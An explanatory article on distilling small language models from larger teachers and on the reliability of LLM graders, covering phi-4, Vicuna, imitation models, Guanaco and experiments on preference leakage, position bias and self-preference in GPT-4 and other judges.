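Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model released in December 2024, had GPT-4o as its teacher. It beat GPT-4o on two of the 13 benchmarks in *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024). On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Phi-4 scored 56.1 percent and GPT-4o scored 50.6. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Phi-4 scored 80.4 percent and GPT-4o scored 74.6. The GPQA lead is only about 11 questions, since the version they used has 198.

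GPT-4o, phi-4's teacher, stayed ahead on other tests, leading by 8 points on HumanEval and by 22 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, phi-4 scored 3 and GPT-4o 39.4, although Microsoft had lowered phi-4's score somewhat by training it to decline questions it could not answer. GPT-4o also led by 16 points on PhiBench, a set of questions that the phi-4 team wrote and used to guide phi-4's development.

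To limit contamination, Abdin and colleagues removed training text that shared word sequences with the benchmarks. For example, their filter caught a training question that gives the weight of a new man in a boat and asks for the number of oarsmen, because a test question uses similar wording but gives the number and asks for the weight. They acknowledge that a rephrased test question can get past such a filter.

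Abdin and colleagues therefore also tested phi-4 on the November 2024 AMC, a set of American school mathematics contests. Its 78 questions came out after they had collected all of phi-4's training data. Phi-4 scored higher than much larger models from leading developers, and three candidate versions of it each averaged more than 89 points out of 150. The researchers had seen two of those three scores when they chose the final version, but say that other factors decided the choice. GPT-4o's only role in the marking was to extract the letter each solution had chosen, so the style of a solution could hardly affect its score. The AMC results are good evidence that phi-4's result on MATH reflects real ability.

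### How phi-4 got past GPT-4o

Abdin and colleagues selected answers that were better than GPT-4o's typical ones. A student that only imitated the typical answers would have trouble beating GPT-4o. For each question collected from websites, they had a model write several independent answers and kept the most common one. They dropped questions on which all the answers agreed, because these were too easy, and questions on which the answers were entirely inconsistent. They also ran synthetic code against tests before using it.

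After supervised fine-tuning, phi-4 went through two rounds of preference optimization. The first used pivotal token search, which looks for single tokens that strongly affect whether a solution succeeds. Phi-4 finishes a partial solution many times, and a program checks the results against the known answer. If the success rate jumps or drops sharply after a particular token, that token and an alternative become a training pair. Often both choices are valid. In one equation, phi-4 could cross-multiply or multiply by each denominator separately, but it succeeded more often when it cross-multiplied.

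In the second round, GPT-4o, as the judge, scored answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and phi-4 for accuracy, style and detail. These scores were used to make about 850,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives phi-4's scores after each kind of training.

| Training | GPQA | MATH | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47.3 | 77.1 | 56.7 |
| With pivotal token pairs | 53.6 | 80.5 | 66.5 |
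| With GPT-4o's verdicts | 52.4 | 77.6 | 69.8 |
| With both | 56.1 | 80.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 50.6 | 74.6 | 75.6 |

On GPQA, phi-4 scored below its teacher, GPT-4o, after supervised fine-tuning and passed it only after preference optimization. Either kind of preference pair was enough to put phi-4 ahead, so GPT-4o's verdicts apparently helped phi-4 give better answers than GPT-4o usually gives. On MATH, the verdicts barely improved phi-4's score.

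GPT-4o's verdicts helped most on Arena-Hard, where the grader is also a GPT-4 model. This would be expected if phi-4 had learned the grader's preferences, especially since the verdicts covered style and detail. But pivotal token pairs, which reward only correct answers, also raised the Arena-Hard score by almost 10 points, so part of the score must reflect better answers.

Phi-4 also scored 10 points higher than Llama-3.3-70B, a model five times its size, on Arena-Hard, but 10 points lower on LiveBench, a benchmark with known answers. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, and phi-4 was better at competition mathematics, a subject in which Li and colleagues found little preference leakage. Even so, the Arena-Hard result would be a poor guide for choosing a general assistant.

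### The phi models of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Microsoft trained phi-4 to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. The Decoder reports that Microsoft made Phi-4-reasoning by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini, and added reinforcement learning for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) compares both models with o3-mini at its high-effort setting. On the 2025 AIME, a harder mathematics contest than the AMC, Phi-4-reasoning scored 63.1 percent, Phi-4-reasoning-plus 78 percent and o3-mini 82.5 percent. Both Phi models beat o3-mini on OmniMath, a collection of olympiad-level problems, but trailed it on science questions and, by about 15 points, on LiveCodeBench, which uses recent programming problems.

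Microsoft advertised Phi-4-reasoning and Phi-4-reasoning-plus as surpassing DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B, a model five times their size, in areas that included coding. On the 2025 AIME, Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 78 percent and the larger model 51.5. But on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the larger model scored 57.5 percent and both Phi models about 53.

Results for the smaller Phi-4-Mini varied with the test. According to the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), its reasoning version and OpenAI's o1-mini both scored about 90 percent on MATH-500, but the Phi model scored 50 percent to o1-mini's 63.6 on the 2024 AIME and trailed by 11 points on GPQA. These results all come from Microsoft, and Zhang and colleagues' independent test included no Phi model later than phi-3.

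*Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (Aneja, Harrison and colleagues, March 2026) describes a phi model that reasons about images as well as text. Faisal (2026) reports in *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model* that Microsoft has since replaced Phi-4-mini in its Edge browser with Aion Instruct, a 2.3-billion-parameter model.

A small student model can therefore outperform its teacher without a grader biased in its favor, at least in narrow domains where developers can check answers and train on the best ones. This method works well for competition mathematics but helps much less with factual knowledge, because choosing the best of several answers does not increase how many facts a small model can store.

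## Vicuna and other chat models trained on ChatGPT's answers

Programs can't check the answers to most questions people ask chatbots, so developers of small chat models depend more on graders than the phi team did. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), a blog post by researchers from Berkeley, Stanford and other universities, helped popularise GPT-4 as a grader. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-13B, a raw language model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. Training took one day on eight graphics processors and cost about $300.

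Vicuna was trained on answers from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and graded by GPT-4, from the next generation of the same family. The title of the post announcing Vicuna credited it with 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality, with an asterisk leading to a note that called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

### What the 90 percent measures

GPT-4 wrote questions in eight categories, such as role play, estimation, coding and mathematics, and the researchers picked ten from each. GPT-4 then saw Vicuna's answer to each question next to a rival's, and marked both out of ten for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. The headline figure compares the two sums of marks:

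relative quality = Vicuna's total ÷ ChatGPT's total × 100

Vicuna's total score was 638 and ChatGPT's was 693. The 92 percent figure is the ratio of these totals, not the share of questions on which Vicuna matched ChatGPT. Suppose a test has three questions, and ChatGPT gets 9 on each, for a total of 27. A student that gets 8 on each has a total of 24, or 89 percent of ChatGPT's quality by this measure, even though it lost every comparison. Another student with marks of 10, 9 and 5 also reaches 89 percent, with one win, one tie and one bad failure. In the real test, GPT-4 rated Vicuna at least as good as ChatGPT on 45 percent of the questions.

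The table gives the totals for all four models compared with Vicuna. Alpaca is a LLaMA model that Stanford researchers fine-tuned on 52,000 answers from an earlier OpenAI model, and Bard was Google's chatbot.

| Rival | Rival's total | Vicuna's total |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 |

Raw LLaMA-13B, which often fails to follow instructions, still got 74 percent of Vicuna's marks. The scale is so compressed that Vicuna's 92 percent of ChatGPT's marks is less impressive than it sounds. Vicuna's own total also ranged from 638 to 704 depending on which model it was compared with, and it got more marks against Alpaca than ChatGPT got against Vicuna.

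Some of the same researchers soon wrote a harder test called MT-bench, a set of 80 handwritten questions, each with a follow-up (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*). GPT-4 scored each model's answers separately and gave GPT-3.5 an average of 7.94, Vicuna-13B 6.39 and LLaMA-13B 2.61. By the earlier calculation, Vicuna now reached 80 percent of GPT-3.5's quality and LLaMA 33 percent. Vicuna's gap with GPT-3.5 varied by subject. In the humanities, Vicuna won 47.5 percent of its comparisons with other models and GPT-3.5 won 53.8 percent, but in mathematics Vicuna won 18 percent and GPT-3.5 won 63.8 percent.

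GPT-4 may have missed many of Vicuna's mathematical errors in the original test. Zheng and colleagues had it grade answers by LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B to ten math questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders. In 14 of the 20 trials, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct. In at least one case, it could solve the problem when asked separately, but the answers it was grading misled it. Failures fell to three when the prompt included a solution GPT-4 had worked out beforehand.

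GPT-4's verdicts also depended on the order of the answers. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare answers to the original 80 questions in both orders. Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 51.3 percent of the questions when its answer came first and on 23.8 percent when it came second. The verdict changed on 37 questions, although the prompt included an instruction to ignore the order. Against Alpaca, Vicuna won 92.5 percent in either position, so the order mattered mainly when the answers were close in quality. Vicuna's lead over Alpaca is therefore much more secure than its near-tie with ChatGPT.

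Three of the researchers also judged the 80 pairs. GPT-4's verdict of win, tie or loss matched their majority verdict 52.7 percent of the time. This rose to 62.5 percent when GPT-4 gave its reasons before its scores and the researchers averaged the scores from several rounds with the answers in both orders.

Shared style is a likelier explanation for why Vicuna came so close to ChatGPT than a bias in GPT-4's grading toward related models. A model trained on ChatGPT's answers can copy their tone and layout, and earn marks for them even when its facts are wrong. Any bias toward related models should have helped ChatGPT, which is also an OpenAI model, at least as much as it helped Vicuna.

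### Students with ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training a series of models on ChatGPT's answers. They started from GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion, and varied the training data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. Most of the data came from ShareGPT, and the rest came from a published collection of ChatGPT answers and two chat servers.

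About 70 crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk compared the student models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts. Three workers rated each pair of answers without knowing which model had written which. They rated about 70 percent of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends but favored ChatGPT slightly more. Both the workers' and GPT-4's ratings soon stopped rising as the training data grew, but they kept rising with the size of the base model.

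But on tests with known answers, the students did not improve on the raw model they started from, however much of the broad ChatGPT data they were trained on, and on some tests they got worse. Gudibande and colleagues used MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects), HumanEval (a coding test), and Natural Questions (questions about facts found in Wikipedia). On Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31 percent, training lowered LLaMA-13B's score from 20 percent to 15 and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 17 to 10.

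Meanwhile, the students' style came steadily closer to ChatGPT's. The table shows how closely answers from raw LLaMA, and from students trained on increasing amounts of data, match ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. The last column compares a second ChatGPT answer with the first, which gives a rough upper limit on similarity.

| Feature | Raw LLaMA | 20M tokens | 80M | 150M | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
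| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Ends with a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

In one example, the question was how actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method, improves on an older method called REINFORCE. ChatGPT and the student both opened with an overview, listed the differences and closed with a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the student's was wrong throughout.

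The crowd workers had no connection to OpenAI and did not know who wrote the answers, so neither preference leakage nor collusion can explain their ratings. They rated the student models' answers highly for much the same reasons that GPT-4 did. Blind human ratings can rule out a grader's bias towards related models, but they don't show whether the answers are true unless the raters know the subject or take the time to look things up. Gudibande and colleagues left out coding prompts because they thought crowd workers could not judge them reliably, but many factual questions are just as hard for a layperson to check.

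The students could learn facts, or at least learn to retrieve them, from more suitable data. After training only on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions, LLaMA-13B's accuracy on that benchmark rose from 20 to 27 percent, closing almost two thirds of the gap to ChatGPT. This fits the idea that a small model can become capable in a narrow domain. Copying ChatGPT's manner also had some value, since the students followed instructions far better than the base models and produced less toxic text.

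Zheng and colleagues' own experiment partly contradicts the finding that more ChatGPT data does not help. They trained three versions of Vicuna-7B on different amounts of ShareGPT data:

| Model | Training tokens from ShareGPT | MMLU | GPT-4's mark on MT-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Vicuna-7B | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B | 184 million | 44.1 | 6.04 |
| Vicuna-7B | 370 million | 47.1 | 6.00 |

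MMLU scores rose by almost 12 points with the full dataset, whereas Gudibande and colleagues had seen no gain. Differences in the training recipe may explain the disagreement. But the experiment also supports the suspicion about style, because about 3,000 conversations were enough to raise GPT-4's mark to 5.95. The next 365 million tokens added almost 10 points on MMLU but practically nothing to the mark, so GPT-4's marks did not reflect a large difference in what the models could answer.

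### Guanaco, trained without ChatGPT's answers

A model could get a high mark from GPT-4 without training on text from OpenAI. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) introduced a way to fine-tune large models with less memory, by storing the original parameters at low precision and training only a small set of added ones. They used it to make the Guanaco models from LLaMA. The training conversations came from OASST1, a collection written by volunteers under guidelines that forbid text from GPT models.

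On Vicuna's 80 questions, GPT-4 scored the 65-billion-parameter Guanaco model at 99.3 percent of ChatGPT's score and the 7-billion-parameter one at 87 percent. A 65-billion-parameter Alpaca, trained on an OpenAI model's answers, got only 70.7 percent. Training on answers from a model related to GPT-4 therefore did not guarantee a high score from GPT-4, and the kind of answer in the training data seems to have mattered more.

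Knowledge had surprisingly little effect on GPT-4's grades. Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, the same base model they used for Guanaco, on FLAN v2, a collection of academic language tasks. The resulting model scored slightly higher than Guanaco on MMLU, a test of knowledge, but its score from GPT-4 was only 48.4 percent of ChatGPT's.

Dettmers and colleagues distrusted these percentages, since nobody had defined what an 8 out of 10 means from one question to the next. They preferred Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into a single number for each player:

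expected win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − model's rating) ÷ 400))

They held two tournaments on the same 80 questions, one with crowd workers as judges and one with GPT-4.

| Model | Elo from people | Elo from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1176 (1st) | 1348 (1st) |
| Guanaco-65B | 1023 (2nd) | 1022 (2nd) |
| Guanaco-7B | 1010 (3rd) | 879 (8th) |
| Guanaco-33B | 1009 (4th) | 992 (3rd) |
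| Vicuna-13B | 984 (5th) | 974 (4th) |
| Guanaco-13B | 975 (6th) | 913 (6th) |
| ChatGPT | 916 (7th) | 966 (5th) |
| Bard | 909 (8th) | 902 (7th) |

GPT-4 rated itself 172 points higher than people did. Against an opponent rated 1000, this raises its expected win rate from about 73 to 88 percent. Self-preference could be the cause, but GPT-4's answers may also have had real advantages that crowd workers missed. Zheng and colleagues found a smaller difference on MT-bench, where GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10 percent higher than people did. They concluded that their data were too limited to determine the cause.

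Vicuna shows no such advantage. GPT-4 rated it 10 points lower than people did. The ratings in each tournament add up to about the same total, so GPT-4's gain under its own grading lowered the other seven models' ratings by 25 points on average. Vicuna's drop was slightly smaller than that, but Bard and Guanaco-65B, which had no known tie to GPT-4, lost even less. People also put Vicuna further ahead of ChatGPT than GPT-4 did. These ratings give no reason to think that Vicuna owed its reputation to lenient grading by a related model.

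Guanaco-7B fell from third place to eighth when GPT-4 replaced the crowd workers as the grader. GPT-4 might have penalised an unfamiliar style, or the crowd workers might have overlooked the mistakes of a small model that writes well. Even the largest Guanaco was confident when it was wrong. When asked to factorise 1833, it said the number was prime and then listed several incorrect factors.

The two rankings had a correlation of 0.55, where 1 means the same order. On single questions, GPT-4's agreement with the majority of human raters was 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The raters did not agree well with each other either, at 0.42, and Dettmers and colleagues often disagreed about whether ChatGPT or Guanaco-65B gave the better answer.

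Zheng and colleagues report much better agreement between GPT-4 and people on MT-bench. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with their raters, mostly graduate students, in 85 percent of cases, and the raters agreed with each other in 81 percent. Many verdicts were easy because the six models ranged widely in quality, from raw LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. For models of similar quality, GPT-4's agreement with people fell to about 70 percent.

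### A weak teacher with a stronger critic

After Vicuna, many developers added a second stage to this kind of training. A student is first trained to copy a teacher's answers, and then a strong model, the critic, judges pairs of answers to provide data for preference optimization or reinforcement learning. Students improved considerably in the second stage. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) attributes this improvement to the critic being a better model than the teacher, rather than to an advantage of feedback over copying. The teacher was usually GPT-3.5 and the critic was GPT-4, so students were not trained on GPT-4's output until the second stage.

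Sharma and colleagues trained several base models on the same ShareGPT questions. In the two-stage version, a student learned to copy GPT-3.5's answers to 10 percent of the questions, then learned from GPT-4's judgments of answers to the rest. This often raised its win rate by more than 10 points over copying GPT-3.5 alone. But students that copied GPT-4's answers to all the questions did as well or better. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the judgments, the second stage added little or nothing. Results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4.

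They suggest that a critic can only choose among the answers it sees, so if a weak student's answers are all mediocre, the student would learn more by copying a strong teacher. They illustrate this with a simulation of 100 possible answers, in which the teacher's choices centred on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. Feedback improved the student, but imitating the teacher improved it more.

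The raw model also limited the results. Llama-7B reached a win rate of 45 percent after learning from verdicts on its own answers, and 47.6 percent with verdicts on answers by Mistral-7B, a stronger model of about the same size. Mistral-7B reached 71.1 percent with verdicts on its own answers and 68.5 percent with verdicts on Llama-7B's. Gudibande and colleagues had also concluded that a better raw model helps more than further imitation.

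The study always used the same model as critic and grader. GPT-4 therefore graded the students that had copied it, so part of their advantage may come from preference leakage. Using Claude as teacher, critic and grader does not remove this problem. An unrelated grader or tests with known answers could have shown how much of the advantage was real.

### Vicuna's place on two leaderboards

Li and colleagues looked for signs of preference leakage in public rankings. They compared AlpacaEval 2.0, where a preview version of GPT-4 is the grader, with LMArena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. For each model they calculated:

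ranking difference = place on LMArena − place on AlpacaEval 2.0

The GPT-4 grader ranked the Vicuna models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters an average of 1.33 places higher than people did. It ranked GPT-4 Preview, which was grading itself, 1.00 place higher. Li and colleagues conclude that preference leakage affects real leaderboards even more than self-preference does.

This is very weak evidence. An average of 1.33 over three models is a total of four places, and if one Vicuna model had ranked one place lower on AlpacaEval 2.0, the average would have been 1.00. The three models also share a developer and most of their training data, so they hardly count as separate cases. Without the same calculation for unrelated models, we can't tell whether a shift of one or two places is unusual. The leaderboards also use different questions, which alone could move a model by a place or two.

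Li and colleagues say they treat the two leaderboards as a case study because few developers disclose which model taught theirs and regrading every model would cost too much. Their controlled experiment is much better evidence of leakage. LMArena votes are also a limited standard here, since voters may like a confident, well-organised answer as much as the crowd workers did. If people and GPT-4 both overrate Vicuna's style, comparing the two rankings will not reveal it.

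### What changed after 2023

The graders of 2023 were unusually sensitive to the order of answers, and some newer models are less so. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the order of information barely affects models that reason at length before answering, while models with fewer than 32 billion parameters show a pronounced bias. Those tests used multiple-choice questions and sets of documents, not pairs of chatbot answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested graders, but only two small ones on 29 questions. GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of the questions and GPT-4.1-mini on 17, a count within the range of chance. However, both graders showed a significant order effect on 24 of the questions when the researchers examined each question separately, so asking in both orders is still a sensible precaution.

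A long, detailed style no longer helps equally with every grader. When Soumik padded answers with filler, three of five graders preferred the longer version, GPT-4o showed almost no preference, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter one. All five still preferred a complete answer to one cut short.

Gudibande and colleagues' pessimism about imitation has held up less well. They expected the teacher's abilities to roughly limit those of its students, but phi-4 later outperformed its teacher in some subjects, although not in factual knowledge. They had acknowledged that imitation could achieve more with much larger, more varied and better data than shared chats.

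## The preference leakage experiment: three teachers, three graders

We can't tell from Vicuna's leaderboard places whether a related grader inflates a student's score, because the models on those leaderboards differed in size, training data and other ways. Li and colleagues therefore trained students that differ only in their teacher. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 questions from the public UltraFeedback collection. The researchers trained three copies of Mistral-7B (7 billion parameters), each on a different teacher's answers, and did the same with Qwen-2.5-14B (14 billion). They used the raw versions of both models because the finished versions might already have learned from another model's text.

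The three teachers then served as graders. Each compared pairs of students that shared a base model, using the 500 questions in Arena-Hard and the 805 in AlpacaEval 2.0. The experiment can show how much a student gains when its own teacher does the grading, but it can't show a small model beating a large one, because the students in each pair are the same size.

### How the score works

The preference leakage score starts from two win rates for each student, one from its own teacher and one from its rival's teacher:

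excess = (win rate from own teacher − average of the two win rates) ÷ average of the two win rates

preference leakage score = (first student's excess + second student's excess) ÷ 2 × 100

Suppose student A wins 60 percent of its comparisons with student B when A's teacher grades, and 40 percent when B's teacher grades. The average is 50, so A's excess is 10 ÷ 50, or 0.2. If there are no ties, B also wins 60 percent under its own teacher and 40 percent under A's, so its excess is also 0.2, and the score is 20 percent. A score of zero usually means the two graders agree, and a negative score means they tend to give their own students fewer wins than the other grader does.

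On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1 percent against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student only 36.8 percent. GPT-4o's win rate for its own student was 19.9 percent above the two graders' average for that student, and Gemini's was 16.9 percent above. The preference leakage score is the mean of these two figures, 18.4 percent.

The score measures how far two graders disagree but doesn't show which is right. In the example with 60 and 40 percent, A may deserve to win 60 percent of the time, in which case A's teacher is fair and B's is off by 20 points. Or A may deserve 50 percent, and each teacher favors its own student by 10 points. Li and colleagues' formal definition of leakage is stricter than their score because it compares a related grader with an unrelated one of equal ability. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses the same problem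 for self-preference by comparing a grader's marks with "gold judgments", which stand in for the answers' real quality.

Ties also distort the score. Arena-Hard allows them, but Li and colleagues count only outright wins. In their figures for the GPT-4o and Gemini students built on Mistral, ties make up more than a third of each grader's verdicts. Counting only wins lowers every win rate, so the same disagreement looks larger in proportion. The published score for this pair is 28.7 percent, but it would be 17.7 percent if each tie counted as half a win for each student.

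### Large scores with Gemini, almost none between GPT-4o and Llama

The table gives the published scores, with a last column that counts Arena-Hard ties as half wins.

| Base model | Teachers, also the graders | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, ties as half wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 18.4% | 28.7% | 17.7% |
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Llama | 1.4% | −1.5% | 1.6% |
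| Mistral-7B | Llama and Gemini | 19.8% | 13.1% | 5.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 18.6% | 37.1% | 25.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Llama | 2.3% | 1.0% | 8.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Llama and Gemini | 18.4% | 25.4% | 18.1% |

Li and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard's scores are higher mostly because its questions are harder. Based on the last column, their treatment of ties seems to explain much of the difference.

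The scores for pairs that include Gemini are too large to be due to chance. Li and colleagues recalculated the Arena-Hard scores 10,000 times on random samples of the questions. All four Gemini pairs stayed clearly above zero, while neither of the two GPT-4o and Llama pairs did. Leakage also appeared when they repeated the GPT-4o and Gemini experiment in Chinese. The exact figures are less certain, because the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini rose from 28.7 to 38.7 percent when the researchers reworded the grading prompt.

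Any explanation of preference leakage has to account for the GPT-4o and Llama pair, whose scores are close to zero even though each grader was judging its own student. In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues suggested that leakage is strongest when two students are about equally good, because the grader then relies on its own preferences. But human graders found Llama's student about as far behind Gemini's as behind GPT-4o's, and the Gemini and Llama pair still had a high score.

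Another possibility is that GPT-4o and Llama favor the same kind of answer. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o gave Llama's Mistral student a 43.1 percent win rate against Gemini's student, higher than the 39.5 percent Llama gave it. Gemini gave it 22.6 percent. Two graders with similar preferences will each rate the other's student highly too, so their preference leakage score will be low. Tests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a fourth teacher and grader fit this only in part. The score for Claude and Llama was also close to zero, but it was 10 to 12 percent for Claude and GPT-4o and 12 to 15 percent for Claude and Gemini. Llama may therefore have a less distinctive style than the others, which would leave its students with less to inherit.

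### Comparing the graders with people

Three trained annotators compared the Mistral students' answers to 100 of the AlpacaEval questions, and a majority vote decided each pair. The table shows how often the human annotators and each grader preferred the first student on those questions.

| Students compared | People | GPT-4o | Gemini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's against Gemini's | 53.0% | 58.4% | 40.2% | 49.4% |
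| GPT-4o's against Llama's | 62.0% | 67.8% | 76.2% | 72.1% |
| Llama's against Gemini's | 36.0% | 46.0% | 17.1% | 39.0% |

Gemini gave its own student 13 points more than people did in one comparison and 19 points more in the other. GPT-4o gave its student 5 to 6 points more, which could be chance with only 100 questions. Llama gave its student 3 points more than people did against Gemini's student, but 10 points less against GPT-4o's. Most of the leakage therefore seems to come from Gemini. The verdicts on all 805 questions show a similar pattern. Llama, which is unrelated to either student, rated GPT-4o's and Gemini's students about even, at 49.5 percent. Compared with Llama's verdict, GPT-4o favoured its own student by 5.6 points and Gemini favoured its own by 12.7.

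A bias of 5 to 20 points can change the result when two models are close. People slightly preferred GPT-4o's student to Gemini's, but Gemini, as the grader, rated its own student higher. A bias of that size could not explain a lead as large as Vicuna's over Alpaca, where GPT-4 picked Vicuna in more than 90 percent of the comparisons.

### Distance between teacher and grader

Li and colleagues then varied how closely the teacher and the grader were related, using only the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

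| Relation between teacher and grader | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 18.4% | 28.7% | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same questions | 20.7% | 17.8% | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different questions | 26.3% | 18.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 7.6% | 10.1% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.2% | 3.3% | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a Mistral model trained on output from GPT-4o or Gemini answered a set of questions. A fresh copy of Mistral learned from those answers, and the original large model graded it. The score hardly fell, although the new copy was never trained on text from its grader. The traits that a large model scores highly can evidently survive two rounds of training, so a developer who trains on data from an open model may unknowingly link the new model to a grader.

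In the family tests, GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro graded the students in the same-series case, and the older GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro graded them in the different-series case. The drop to 2.8 percent may reflect the distance between generations, as Li and colleagues suggest, but the older models are also weaker graders. If some of their verdicts were close to random, both win rates would move towards 50 percent and the score would shrink even if the bias stayed the same.

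Developers seldom train on one teacher's text alone. Li and colleagues therefore replaced some of the teacher's 30,000 answers with human-written text or with answers from a mixture of other models, so that the teacher supplied 10 to 70 percent of the data. The leakage score rose with the teacher's share, and they found no threshold below which leakage disappeared.

A test with newer graders found no such pattern. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol graded two students with 8 billion parameters, trained on data written by Claude to act as dental hygiene coaches. If Claude favoured its own students, its marks should have risen relative to GPT-6.1 Sol's as the training set grew from 1,000 examples to its full size. No quality measure showed this for both students. But the comparison would miss a bias that was already present at 1,000 examples,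 and that many may be enough to pass on a style. Vicuna's mark from GPT-4 had almost stopped rising after about 3,000 conversations.

### Copying answers or learning from verdicts

How a student learned mattered as much as the relation between teacher and grader. Students trained on the teachers' answers with supervised fine-tuning had an average score of 23.6 percent. For preference optimization, Li and colleagues first trained Mistral on conversations written by people, then had it produce two answers to each question and had GPT-4o or Gemini choose the better one. The score after this training was 5.2 percent. When the student saw four of the teacher's answers as examples in its prompt but was not trained on them, the score was −2.7 percent.

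The lower score of the student trained on GPT-4o's verdicts may seem surprising, because verdicts express a grader's preferences directly and thousands of them should teach the student GPT-4o's preferences. The score fits the idea that style passes through copied prose, but a student trained only to choose between two of its own answers may also change less overall, which would lower the score whatever causes the leakage. Comparing students that had moved equally far from the base model would separate these explanations.

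### Why small students might show more leakage

The paper's claim about student size changed between versions. In February 2025, Li and colleagues compared Qwen-2.5-14B with Mistral-7B, found more leakage in the larger model, and reasoned that larger students are better at memorising a teacher's hidden preferences. The final version reverses this conclusion after tests on 13 students from three model families, with GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers and graders. A sentence in its appendix still repeats the old conclusion.

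| Student | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 18.2% | 35.4% | 26.8% |
| Llama-3-3B | 16.4% | 32.5% | 24.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.8% | 30.9% | 23.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 21.2% | 40.9% | 31.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 23.2% | 38.0% | 30.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 20.1% | 50.7% | 35.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 22.1% | 32.2% | 27.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 18.6% | 37.1% | 27.9% |
| Qwen-3-0.6B | 23.8% | 39.8% | 31.8% |
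| Qwen-3-1.7B | 20.1% | 40.0% | 30.2% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 17.2% | 30.9% | 24.1% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 17.4% | 33.9% | 25.7% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 19.4% | 31.7% | 25.6% |

Students with 3 billion parameters or fewer generally show more leakage than larger students in the same family. In the Llama-3 and Qwen-3 families, the smallest student has the highest average leakage. In Qwen-2.5, the 3-billion-parameter student has a higher average than the two smaller ones and all the larger ones.

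Li and colleagues contrast this with ordinary data contamination, which usually affects larger models more because they memorise more. They conjecture that a small student can learn only superficial features that recur throughout the training text, such as its format, while a larger student also learns more of the content. If this is right, related graders inflate scores most for small models, whose high scores are also the most surprising.

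The evidence for the trend is modest. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which has no ties, the smallest and largest students in each family differ by 2 to 5 points. The differences on Arena-Hard are mostly larger, but rewording the prompt moved one Arena-Hard score by 10 points, and small students could produce more ties, which alone would raise the score. A more serious objection is that small students write worse answers. If both answers in a pair are poor, a grader has less substance to judge and may decide by style, even if the small student absorbed no more of its teacher's style than a large one would.

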